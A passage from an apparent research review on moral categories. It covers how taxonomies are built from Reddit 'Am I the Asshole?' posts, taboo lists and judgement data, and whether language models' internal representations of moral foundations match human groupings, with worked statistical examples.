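Another study, with 367 participants, corrected for this. Participants also judged how likely each act was when they knew nothing about the person, and the researchers subtracted that figure:

$$\text{support}=P(\text{act}\mid\text{earlier act})-P(\text{act})$$

An earlier act raised the likelihood of another in the same branch of the new tree by 13.3 points, and of one in a different branch by 3.6. For the two-branch tree, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both trees therefore group related acts to some extent, and the new one does so somewhat better. The new tree fitted the answers of 62 per cent of participants better, but the advantage was small for most individuals, with a median correlation in its favour of only 0.04.

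The advantage comes mainly from the comparisons involving liberty. In six of those eight, care or fairness was significantly more closely tied to authority or loyalty than to liberty. Only one of the eight comparisons involving purity was significant. Once rarity is taken into account, there is fair evidence that people distinguish liberty from care and fairness, but little that they distinguish purity from authority and loyalty.

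In a final study, participants learned of two earlier acts, and 96 per cent of participants gave answers that fitted the new tree better. But the researchers did not subtract the baseline this time, and the new tree predicted high ratings for all the common violations and low ratings for all the rare ones, so participants who simply rated rare acts as unlikely would have produced the same pattern.

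The study also took its violations from the six foundations, so it could rearrange those foundations but not discover a new one. Landy and Bartels name honesty as a likely omission.

Even a perfect version of this tree would not refute the older grouping, because the two describe different relations. In surveys, people who value care also tend to value fairness, and people who value loyalty tend to value authority and purity. But someone predicting another person's behaviour may see a colleague who insults the boss as a rule-breaker and expect them to be unfair too. A network's hierarchy should be compared with the human grouping based on the same relation. For example, if its distances reflect which values the same writers support, it should be compared with the survey grouping.

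### Three taxonomies from one forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users give a verdict and usually a reason. Three research teams have derived categories from this forum, including 47 topics, 29 types of dilemma and 60 values.

In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) used a topic model, which treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and a post as a mixture of topics. A standard statistical check suggested about 40 clusters, but several of these were very large and had no clear subject, so the researchers chose 70. Three annotators then named each cluster. They agreed on the exact name for 17 clusters and could not agree on any name for three. Merging clusters with the same name, including five named "family", left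 47 topics.

The researchers sorted the topics by consensus into identities, aspects, processes, events and things. According to the team's summary page, *aita overview*, aspects concern how something is done and include hygiene, manners and safety. Most of the 47 topics are subjects people quarrel about, such as money, pets and restaurants, rather than moral concepts. The word counts that produced them contain no information about which act was wrong or why.

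Combinations of topics are more revealing. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much more often two topics occur together than chance predicts:

$$\text{PMI}(k,k')=\log_2\frac{p(k,k')}{p(k)\,p(k')}$$

If two topics each appear in 10 per cent of posts, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 4 per cent, the result is 2. Race and food occur together unusually often, although food is hardly a moral topic on its own. The researchers suggest that such pairs produce dilemmas against a background of social expectations.

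The researchers also searched the posts for words from a moral foundations dictionary. Posts about religion often contained words for sanctity and loyalty, as moral foundations theory would predict. Nearly every post about family contained a word for care, but this is weak evidence because one word was enough for a post to count, and the posts average almost 400 words.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, began by reading. Three of the researchers went through about 400 posts, listed what someone might have done wrong in each, and revised the list using another 100. A further 1,227 people applied the resulting 29 types to 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their labels extended them to all 369,161. The researchers grouped the types into six themes:

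| Theme | Some of its types |
|---|---|
| Fairness and proportionality | Unfair division, unfair procedure, overreaction |
| Feelings | Private emotion, showing too little emotion |
| Harm and offence | Intentional, unintended and risked harm |
| Honesty | Lying, cheating, revealing a secret, reporting to authority |
| Relational obligation | Broken promise, failing to do what a partner or relative expects |
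| Social norms | Rudeness, invading privacy, being judgemental |

The researchers formed these themes by meaning and deliberately avoided clustering. Intentional and unintended harm rarely occur in the same post, so clustering types by how often they occur together would tend to separate them, even though both are kinds of harm. Grouping by meaning leaves more to the researchers' discretion. For instance, they put stealing under social norms in their list but under fairness in their description of the method.

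Readers seldom needed a category that was missing from the list. Their agreement is harder to assess, because the researchers counted readers as agreeing on a post if at least two of them chose the same type. Readers met this standard on 88 per cent of posts, but three readers who each picked three types at random would meet it about two thirds of the time.

The results support Landy and Bartels's suspicion about honesty. Cheating and lying were judged negatively 45 and 43 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for intentional harm, though Yudkin and colleagues caution that the forum probably excludes the worst harms. The most common type of behaviour, found in 44 per cent of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. This resembles disloyalty, but a quarrel about housework is more about what people in a household owe each other than about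 loyalty.

Some types matched Moral Foundations Theory. Unfair division had a correlation of 0.29 with the fairness foundation, the highest highlighted in the paper, while lying, revealing secrets and invading privacy had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. The researchers conclude that everyday moral experience cannot be reduced to the theory's values. They may be right, but they measured the foundations with a word dictionary. It may have missed some correlations, since even unfair division correlated only weakly with fairness.

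To check whether Reddit was unusual, the researchers asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types on Reddit and in the survey correlated at 0.73. This is good evidence that the forum's dilemmas are ordinary. It is weaker evidence for the categories, because the researchers coded the survey with the list they had made for Reddit. A fresh analysis of the survey might have divided the same experiences differently.

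Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, classified the reasons in the replies. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements. A language model extracted 3,783 expressions of value from reasons that people and other language models had given, and a clustering procedure sorted these into 73 groups. The groups were poor ones, with a silhouette score of 0.09. For each item, this score compares the average distance $a$ to its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

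$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Well-separated groups score close to 1. A score of 0.09 could mean that items are 0.91 units from their own group and 1 unit from the next.

GPT-4o-mini then named the groups and moved expressions between them, and five people revised the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values, which would be more surprising if they had started from the raw expressions. The final categories therefore depend at least as much on this editing as on the clustering.

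The list is broad but doesn't group values into larger categories. Care, compassion, nurturing and thoughtfulness are all separate entries, as are punctuality and convenience. The list includes loyalty but not authority or sanctity. People use this range, since the ten values they mention most often make up only 35 per cent of all mentions.

The detail also improved prediction. When Russo and colleagues told language models how much weight to give each of the 60 values, based on what people cite for each topic, the average gap between the models' and people's rates of approval fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. Weights for six moral foundations did not improve the match. On 300 new dilemmas, weights for the 60 values reduced the gap from 24 points to 11. Specific values seem to carry information that the broad categories lose, at least for posts from this forum.

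Dana's case would receive quite different labels from these studies:

| Study | What it classifies | Likely labels for Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | What the story is about | Work, friends, money |
| Yudkin and colleagues | What someone may have done wrong | Stealing, reporting to authority |
| Russo and colleagues | The value given as a reason | Loyalty, honesty, property |

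Yudkin and colleagues put reporting to authority under honesty, but a researcher using Moral Foundations Theory would probably put it under loyalty or authority. A network could reproduce one of these taxonomies perfectly and look disorganised when scored against the other.

### Beyond modern English

An English-language forum with many young users is a poor place to look for some moral concerns. Landy and Bartels suggest that purity might fall under the propriety branch in a culture where purity rules govern ordinary behaviour.

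*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) derives moral categories from taboo lists, which are inventories of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment. Some of the lists come from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel, and anthropologists recorded others in modern times. AI models generalised from the lists to a set of moral categories, which human respondents and other models compared with existing frameworks. The new set did well enough that the study concludes moral categories can be built from such texts.

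This is a useful test of breadth, but the method is not free of theory. Language models are trained on a great deal of modern moral psychology and may reuse its categories when they generalise. The texts are also biased. A list of what angers the gods will probably contain more religious offences than everyday life does, just as the Reddit forum contains more quarrels between relatives.

### Grouping cases by people's verdicts

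Cases can also be grouped by how people judge them, whatever they are about. Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025), in *Morality Is Contextual*, do this with a system called COMETH, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, such as "performs euthanasia", and a clustering procedure sorts the actions into six groups.
2. Within each action, COMETH groups scenarios that divide opinion in a similar way. It calls these groups contexts.
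3. A language model lists short factual features of each context, such as "food for family", and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH then learns how strongly each feature points to each context.

To predict the verdict on a scenario, COMETH uses its features to choose a context and gives that context's most common verdict.

The data are 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The actions come from three rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality: do not kill, do not deceive and do not break the law. The upper levels of this hierarchy were therefore fixed in advance, and only the contexts emerged from people's judgements. Each of the 101 participants judged about 50 scenarios, choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about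 17 verdicts.

COMETH compares a scenario's verdicts $P$ with a context's average verdicts $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_r P(r)\ln\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The shares for blame, neutral and support were 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. The nearest context averaged 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. The divergence between the two was about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.12, so the scenario joined that context. If no context had been close enough, COMETH would have started a new one. It also merges contexts that become very similar.

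The researchers set the threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 verdicts, where chance has little effect. With only 17 verdicts, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.06, and roughly one scenario in eight would miss the threshold for its true context. Some of the contexts may therefore exist only because of who happened to answer.

COMETH also groups scenarios into contexts by people's verdicts, not their reasons. If people were equally divided over stealing food for hungry children and stealing documents that expose corruption, COMETH would put both in one context. The features help to separate such reasons afterwards. For euthanasia, a feature for explicit consent points towards a context in which people mostly support the act. But the features often leave considerable doubt. In the farmer's case, they favoured the correct context with a probability of only about 38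 per cent.

COMETH matched the majority verdict in about 60 per cent of scenarios, which Morlat and colleagues say is roughly double the rate for language models that give a verdict directly. Their detailed results show a smaller gain. Mistral-7B averaged 36 per cent when asked directly and 60 per cent with COMETH, while the larger Qwen model rose from 45 to 59 per cent. A third model, Llama, is hard to compare because it often failed to give one of the three permitted verdicts.

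COMETH's agreement with the majority varied widely between actions. It matched the majority in 82 to 94 per cent of cases of killing to protect, but in only 22 to 38 per cent of lies for self-interest, where random guessing would score about 33. Qwen did better on those lies when asked directly. COMETH's scores may be slightly too high, because the language model apparently wrote the features after seeing every scenario sorted into its context, including the ones later used for testing.

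The numbers of action groups and context groups both depend on the procedure. When the researchers used a silhouette score to set the number of action groups, the procedure produced between 7 and 14 instead of 6, mostly by subdividing the original actions. For the contexts, a standard clustering method produced fewer groups than COMETH, and sometimes grouped scenarios that 40 per cent of people condemned with others that 80 per cent condemned. Both methods matched majority verdicts about equally well, so that measure cannot be used to determine which set of contexts is closer to people's own distinctions.

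## Whether learned groupings match human moral categories

A network could match people's verdicts on moral cases without grouping the cases as people do. Measuring which moral concepts the network places close together tests its groupings more directly. Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* makes this measurement for six moral foundations.

### Six directions at every layer

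The study covers three open models from the research institute Ai2, none of them trained to follow instructions. The first is an ordinary transformer with 16 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The second is the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier noise tests, which also has 16 layers. The third is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers and 7.3 billion parameters, included to test whether size affects the results.

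Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote the pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic checks removed poor ones. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation at every layer on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the foundation's direction at that layer.

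Nearly all the probes were almost perfect, so their accuracy says little about how the foundations are related. The angles between the directions say more, and they could form three patterns:

| Pattern | Average cosine | What the model would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Near 1 | A single signal for moral content |
| Isolation | Near 0 | Six unrelated concepts |
| Integration | In between | Six concepts with something in common |

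All three models showed integration. Depending on the layer, the average cosine between pairs of foundations was 0.22 to 0.27 in the small model, 0.22 to 0.29 in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.19 to 0.24 in the large one. But integration does not require the foundations to form groups. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.26, the model would have one broad concept with six specific ones beneath it and no groups in between.

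### What the foundations share

Six probes that each compare striking sentences with dull ones might resemble each other because they all detect strikingness, whatever their subject. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built directions in the same way for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these directions was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations.

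The matched neutral sentences were essential. When the six non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral statements, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, because each direction included whatever set that pool apart from other text. If the pool had consisted of weather reports, for example, all six directions would have pointed away from weather.

The foundations therefore have something in common, but it may not be morality. Psychologists chose the foundations as kinds of moral concern, whereas tense and topic are not kinds of one thing. Six kinds of illness, each with its own neutral sentences, would probably also have a positive average cosine. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional charge and suggests a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences. The study does not include that comparison, so the concept at the top of this hierarchy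 could be as broad as "something bad happened".

The shared part formed early in the small model's training. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. This is consistent with the model learning a general signal first and then slowly separating the foundations within it. But the fall is small, and some of the rise probably occurred because the probes had nothing to detect at the start.

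### Ten ways to divide six foundations

Reblitz-Richardson looked for intermediate groups by merging the closest directions step by step. The individualizing group (care, fairness and liberty) and the binding group (loyalty, authority and sanctity) did not appear as the two main branches at any layer of any model.

A second test took the average cosine within the two groups and subtracted the average between them. At layer 7 of the small model, this gave 0.265 − 0.260 = 0.005. To see whether chance could explain such a difference, the test repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. The number of ways to choose three from six is

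$$\binom{6}{3}=\frac{6\times5\times4}{3\times2\times1}=20.$$

Choosing the three individualizing foundations produces the same division as choosing the three binding ones, so the 20 ways to choose three foundations give only 10 distinct divisions. The theory's division had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck, so even first place would not have met the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. It never ranked above fourth in the small model or above third in the large one.

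A seventh foundation would have solved the problem, because seven concepts can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways, which lowers the smallest possible probability to about 0.03. Some versions of the theory already have seven foundations because they split fairness in two.

Care and sanctity were paired most consistently, sharing a cluster at 10 of the small model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern the protection of something vulnerable. The published cosines cast doubt on this explanation. At all three layers they cover, care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair (0.23 against 0.26 at layer 7, for example). A clustering procedure can merge two concepts because neither resembles the rest. Sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers is also not very surprising. If each tree is cut into two clusters, any two of the six foundations will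 share one at least 40 per cent of the time by chance, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar trees, so the layers are not independent.

### Liberty in the wrong place

At layer 7, loyalty and authority merged first, and liberty joined them. Care and fairness formed a separate pair, and sanctity then joined the larger group. Apart from liberty, these two groups are exactly those in the original five-foundation theory. The published cosines for the last layer give the same tree.

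There are ten ways to divide five foundations into a pair and a group of three. In a calculation from the published cosines, the theory's division ranks first of the ten at layer 0 and second at layers 7 and 15. The top-ranked division at those two later layers groups care with sanctity, and fairness with loyalty and authority, similar to the arrangement Yu and colleagues found in most of their 14 models. This is only suggestive, because the three layers belong to one model and the directions at layer 0 are unreliable. Still, much of the mismatch with the theory seems to come from liberty, which Landy and Bartels's participants also separated from care and fairness.

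Shared vocabulary could explain why liberty ended up close to authority. Sentences about oppression and sentences about defying authority both tend to mention bosses, officials and governments. Liberty and authority were already the most similar pair at layer 0, where the model has done little processing beyond the words themselves.

### Can two foundations make a dilemma?

In cases like Dana's, concerns conflict, and a model might represent the conflict by combining its representations of those concerns. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours of agony. For each pair, a probe trained to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences gave a dilemma direction $d$.

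The two foundation directions, $a$ and $b$, define a plane. The test measures how much of $d$ lies in it. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the share is

$$S=\cos^2(d,a)+\cos^2(d,b).$$

With cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, $S$ is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. A dilemma made up entirely of its two foundations would score 1. The study adjusts for foundations that are not at right angles.

Averaged over layers, the score was 0.091 for a dilemma's own foundations and 0.039 for pairs of foundations it did not involve. At layer 13, the average cosine similarity was 0.273 between dilemmas that shared a foundation and 0.196 between those that shared none. The results were similar in the other two models. The representation of a conflict between care and authority therefore seems to contain a little of the representation of each.

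About nine tenths of the dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this remainder as a sign that the model represents the tension between the two concerns. It could equally come from other differences between the dilemmas and their neutral sentences, plus the error in estimating a direction from 16 pairs. Writing style is part of it, since the study found that the dilemmas clustered apart from the single-foundation sentences largely because they read more like stories.

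The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as the model representing both claims without selecting one. But the contributions could look the same if the model only detected a patient and a protocol in the same sentence. A better control would be text that involves both foundations without a conflict, such as a description of a nurse who relieves a patient's pain exactly as the rules require. If that text produced the same direction, the direction would not represent tension between the foundations.

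### How much can 32 pairs show?

Each foundation probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions would separate the sentences equally well. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the pairs. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals, with one slight exception. This suggests that the directions don't depend heavily on which pairs from this set are used, but the resamples reuse the same sentences, so they don't test whether new sentences would produce similar directions.

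Noise also makes different foundations look less alike. Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors are unrelated. Two foundations with a true cosine of 0.4 would then appear to have a cosine of about 0.26 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4). The small differences that determine the shape of the tree could easily be noise.

As a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson estimated the directions again from 30 new short scenarios, five per foundation, that psychologists had written and validated. In the large model, the cosine between the original and new directions for the same foundation ranged from only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Directions for different foundations within the original set had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at another layer. The same foundation's directions were therefore less similar across the two sets than different foundations'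 directions were, on average, within the original set. Five scenarios per foundation are very few, but this is a poor result for directions meant to represent the foundations in general.

Reblitz-Richardson counts the new scenarios as a successful replication because their six directions also had positive cosines, averaging 0.62 at one layer. However, this comparison used a shared neutral baseline, the same method that produced an average cosine of 0.53 for unrelated concepts such as tense and topic.

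The language model that wrote the original sentences may also have reused particular settings and phrases for each foundation. When a clustering procedure grouped the moral sentences by their activations in the large model, without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, which suggests that foundation is not the main way the sentences differ. The best match at any layer scored 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

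### Do people have the two groups?

The main evidence on whether people divide the moral foundations into two groups comes from questionnaires. Researchers analyse the answers with factor models, which explain correlations between answers using a few hidden quantities. In a hierarchical factor model, the answers depend on five foundations, which in turn depend on two broader factors.

Suppose every foundation has a loading of 0.8 on its broad factor, and the two broad factors correlate at 0.5. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between care and fairness, and of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 between care and loyalty. Because it fits ten correlations with only six numbers (five loadings and one correlation), it can never fit the answers better than a model in which the five foundations correlate freely. The case for the two groups depends on whether the two-factor model fits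 almost as well in many populations.

The evidence for this division is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson, citing Graham's work, says that surveys across cultures have validated it. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues that found it much less stable. In that study's network analyses of questionnaire answers, the relations between foundations varied considerably between societies. The foundations often formed a single connected network instead of two clusters, and no higher-level pattern held everywhere. *Remapping the foundations of morality* adds to the doubt, since it found that existing models fit the main questionnaire poorly.

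In the five-foundation version, the individualizing group contains only care and fairness, so it depends on the correlation between them. Yu and colleagues note that fairness does not always go with care in samples from outside Western, educated and wealthy societies. Where it doesn't, the individualizing group disappears. Human populations therefore don't share a single arrangement for a language model to match, and a model that places fairness near authority may resemble some populations more than others.

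### A study that does find the hierarchy

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable result. They found a hierarchical arrangement consistent with Moral Foundations Theory in several mid-sized language models. The foundations were easiest to decode in the middle layers. Those layers also best matched brain activity in the posterior cingulate cortex and predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

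Their main method, representational similarity analysis, compares two tables of similarities, such as one from a model and one from the brain, without matching individual neurons to individual units. When one of the tables comes from a hierarchical theory, the lower level of the hierarchy can produce a match by itself. Suppose the theory's table scores a pair of texts 2 if they concern the same foundation, 1 if they concern different foundations in the same group, and 0 otherwise. A model that separates five foundations but has no groups would still correlate with this table at about 0.8, given many texts per foundation. Evidence for the groups therefore has to come from pairs of texts about different foundations, and those comparisons went against the theory in the other two studies.

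Karami and colleagues also found axes at right angles for the foundations and for broader categories above them. They used partial least squares, which finds axes that correlate with the labels it is given and makes those axes independent of each other, so the right angles are a product of the method. The link with judged wrongness is more informative, though a model could predict wrongness from severity alone.

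Brain data can also show a hierarchy that differs from the theory's. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) compared brain responses to violations of harm and purity. Physical and psychological harms produced similar patterns in one region, the precuneus. Purity behaved like two concepts, because violations involving disease and those involving sex engaged different sets of regions, and people's ratings showed the same split. The researchers had chosen these categories in advance, so the study could not have revealed a different division.

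### One kind of wrong or several?

Pluralists such as Graham and harm theorists such as Schein and Gray agree that people can tell disloyalty from impurity. They disagree about whether people judge the two immoral because of separate concerns or because of the same perception that someone has hurt a vulnerable victim.

Yu and colleagues argue that their separable directions support pluralism, because a model with a single moral dimension would have merged the foundations. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that the arrangement of the foundations is not evidence for or against the theory as an account of human morality. This caution is justified, because a purely harm-based model could also produce separable directions.

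A hypothetical model records only how much harm a text describes, how religious it is and how military it is. Stories about sanctity average (3, 4, 0), stories about loyalty average (3, 0, 4) and neutral texts average (0, 0, 0). The directions from the neutral average to the two foundation averages have a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36. They are easy to separate and share a positive component, which is the pattern called integration. But harm is the only moral quantity in the model, and the two foundations differ only in topic.

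If the neutral texts are instead as religious or military as the violations, at (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), both directions become (3, 0, 0) and their cosine is 1. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs are matched for topic, so their low cosines are better evidence against a single dimension than low cosines from unmatched pairs. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the settings of their scenarios and checking length and sentiment, but they did not match each violation with a neutral text on the same topic.

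Differences in vocabulary are harder to remove, because "betrayed" and "desecrated" are different words whatever makes the acts wrong. The word-checking program had already sorted most of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences correctly. The same kind of probe also detected tense and grammatical number perfectly, so finding a direction for a concept in a language model does not show that the concept has its own mechanism in moral judgement.

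An earlier study, *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023), shows how a method can build in a separation. Fitz examined sentence embeddings from an OpenAI model based on GPT-3.5 and made a fairness axis by adding up five differences, such as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful" and "it was joyous" minus "it was sad". The method divides this axis into overlapping ranges, clusters the sentences within each range, and draws a map with a dot for each cluster and a line between clusters that share sentences. The map had a fair region and an unfair one, which Fitz took as evidence that the model had learned a moral dimension.

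Two clusters can share a sentence only if their ranges overlap, so the fair end of the map could never have connected directly to the unfair end. Only a gap in the middle would be informative. Fitz says in one place that the two regions are unconnected and in another that a cluster of ambiguous sentences joins them. One would also expect a thin middle from a corpus with equal numbers of fair and unfair sentences. The axis broadly agreed with people's labels, but it was made from harm, sadness and punishment, which, if anything, fits Schein and Gray's view. The study covers only fairness, so it cannot show how foundations are grouped.

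Brain studies leave the same question open. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, found that judging violations of any foundation engaged areas that people use to think about other minds. Each foundation also had its own pattern of cortical activity. The shared areas fit an account based on agents and victims, and the distinct patterns fit pluralism, unless those patterns too reflect what the stories were about.

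Two experiments would test the theories more directly. The first would vary topic and foundation independently. Some stories could have a soldier abandon a comrade, disobey an officer or beat a prisoner, and others could have a hospital worker do the equivalent. If directions learned from the military stories could sort the hospital stories by foundation, topic would not explain the separation. The second would collect people's ratings of how much harm they see in each text, find a direction for those ratings and remove it from the activations. The foundation directions should still help predict how wrong people think an act is if pluralism is right, but should add little if Schein and Gray's theory is right.

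### Does a human-like arrangement help a model learn?

A human-like arrangement of concepts might be useful even if it follows no existing theory. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 actions adapted from the justice part of ETHICS, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs, and another 200 to rate the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness and loyalty. Similarities from 20 language and embedding models had rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.40 with people's, and GPT-4's were the most human-like.

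A simple learning program then used each model's similarities to predict the ratings:

$$\hat y=K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

Here $y$ holds the ratings of actions the program has tried, $K$ the similarities among them, and $K_*$ their similarities to new actions. If the tried actions are unrelated to each other, the predicted rating of a new action is the sum of their ratings, each weighted by its similarity to the new action. Suppose stealing a quarter has a morality rating of 10 and paying for a coffee has 70. If refusing to pay a taxi driver has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, its predicted rating is 8 + 14 = 22.

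Each program learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions, with a rank correlation of 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. On the new actions, the correlation was also positive for loyalty (0.60), honesty (0.41) and fairness (0.35), but negative for the actions' difficulty (−0.24).

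The more human-like models may also be better in other ways, which could explain these correlations. Wynn and colleagues addressed this by gradually blending each model's similarities with people's, which improved the results for every model. They also tried similarities based only on the length of each description. In 1,000 rounds on new actions, the program made about 438 immoral choices with these similarities, compared with about 18 with people's.

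This is good evidence that the arrangement of the actions matters for such a program, but it does not show that the useful part is a hierarchy, or even a set of distinct values. People may have called two actions similar because both were mean, so their similarity ratings may already have contained part of the answer. One could test whether hierarchy matters by turning people's ratings into a tree, deriving new similarities from it and checking whether the program learns as well as before.

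The benefit was also much smaller for language models that chose actions directly. Most of them averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and the correlation between how human-like their similarities were and how moral their choices were was only 0.10. They already had enough information about the actions to avoid most of the bad ones, so a better arrangement of the actions could improve their choices only slightly.

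Harder tests may reveal more of a difference between learned groupings and human moral categories. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for a prototype structure like the one Churchland proposed, in which opposed moral categories lie apart and typical cases are more central than unusual ones. The models often lacked one or both features. Training that corrected the models' answers left this structure unchanged, but changing the representations themselves made the models more resistant to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail).

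## Whether people can read the learned concepts, and whether they transfer

A network's moral concepts could be useful without matching any theory, but only if people can tell what the concepts are and the network still recognises them in new texts. Researchers usually study whether concepts are readable by explaining single predictions, most often by highlighting the words that influenced the prediction. In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, He and Gui (2022) say such explanations should be easy for people to understand and faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on.

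An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose someone trains a loyalty classifier on football fans' posts about their clubs, which constantly mention the manager. The classifier gives "Dana betrayed her closest friend by telling the manager" a probability of 0.90 for loyalty. Deleting "betrayed" lowers this to 0.85, but deleting "manager" instead lowers it to 0.30.

| Explanation | Easy to understand? | Faithful? |
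|---|---|---|
| Highlight "betrayed" and "friend" | Yes | No |
| Print every weight and activation | No | Yes |
| Highlight "manager" | Yes | Yes |

The last explanation looks silly only because the classifier is bad, and it is the one that would help someone find the fault. An explanation is called plausible if it agrees with common sense, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the classifier, and the classifier may still be bad. The names people give sparse-autoencoder features and COMETH's readable features can also be tested for both plausibility and faithfulness.

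### From single words to a moral vocabulary

*What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) presents Tomea, a method that combines explanations of many tweets into a picture of a whole concept. The researchers trained a BERT classifier for each of the seven topics in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, such as Hurricane Sandy and the #MeToo movement.

Tomea first measures each word's influence with a technique called SHAP, which adds the word to different combinations of the other words and averages the change in the prediction. Suppose a text has two important words:

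| Words present | Probability of betrayal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "Friend" | 0.2 |
| "Betrayed" | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

"Betrayed" adds 0.4 by itself and 0.6 when "friend" is already there, so its influence is the average, 0.5. "Friend" adds 0.1 by itself and 0.3 when "betrayed" is already there, so its influence is 0.2. The two influences add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

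Tomea then merges different forms of a word, such as "betray" and "betrayed", and adds up the influence over all the tweets on a topic. This gives a scored word list for each of the ten virtues and vices in each topic, 70 lists in all. To compare a concept across two topics, Tomea standardises the scores and takes the $n$ words that both lists contain:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_w (a_w-b_w)^2}$$

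Here $a_w$ and $b_w$ are the scores of word $w$ in the two topics. The overall distance between the topics is the square root of the sum of the ten concepts' squared distances.

Adding up a word's influence over tweets mixes influence with frequency, so a common word with a weak effect can outrank a rare word with a strong effect. Dividing by $n$ also makes topics that share more words look closer. If scores typically differ by 1, the distance is about 0.032 with 1,000 shared words and 0.016 with 4,000.

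### When subversion changes its vocabulary

The All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets were one of the closest pairs of topics. "Equality" strongly indicated fairness in both. Subversion, the vice opposed to authority, differed most. Words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" strongly indicated subversion in the All Lives Matter tweets, while "encourage" and "defiance" did in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues conclude that subversion is something bad in the first topic and something to encourage in the second.

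That reading is reasonable, but word lists leave out context. "Encourage" could come from tweets that encourage defiance or from tweets that accuse someone of encouraging violence, and a reader would have to see the tweets to know which.

Liscio and colleagues also asked 159 people to compare the lists. Each person saw the ten most influential words for one concept in three topics, and judged which of two topics the third resembled more. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.4 with Tomea's distances, but the figure varied greatly between concepts:

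| Concept | Correlation | Concept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.74 | Degradation | 0.35 |
| Betrayal | 0.63 | Care | 0.34 |
| Harm | 0.57 | Cheating | 0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | Authority | 0.20 |
| Subversion | 0.51 | Purity | −0.05 |

The number of tweets with each label explains little of this variation. Some disagreement was inevitable, because people saw only ten words while Tomea compared thousands. The task also tested understanding only narrowly. A more demanding test would show people the lists and ask them to predict how the classifier would label a new tweet.

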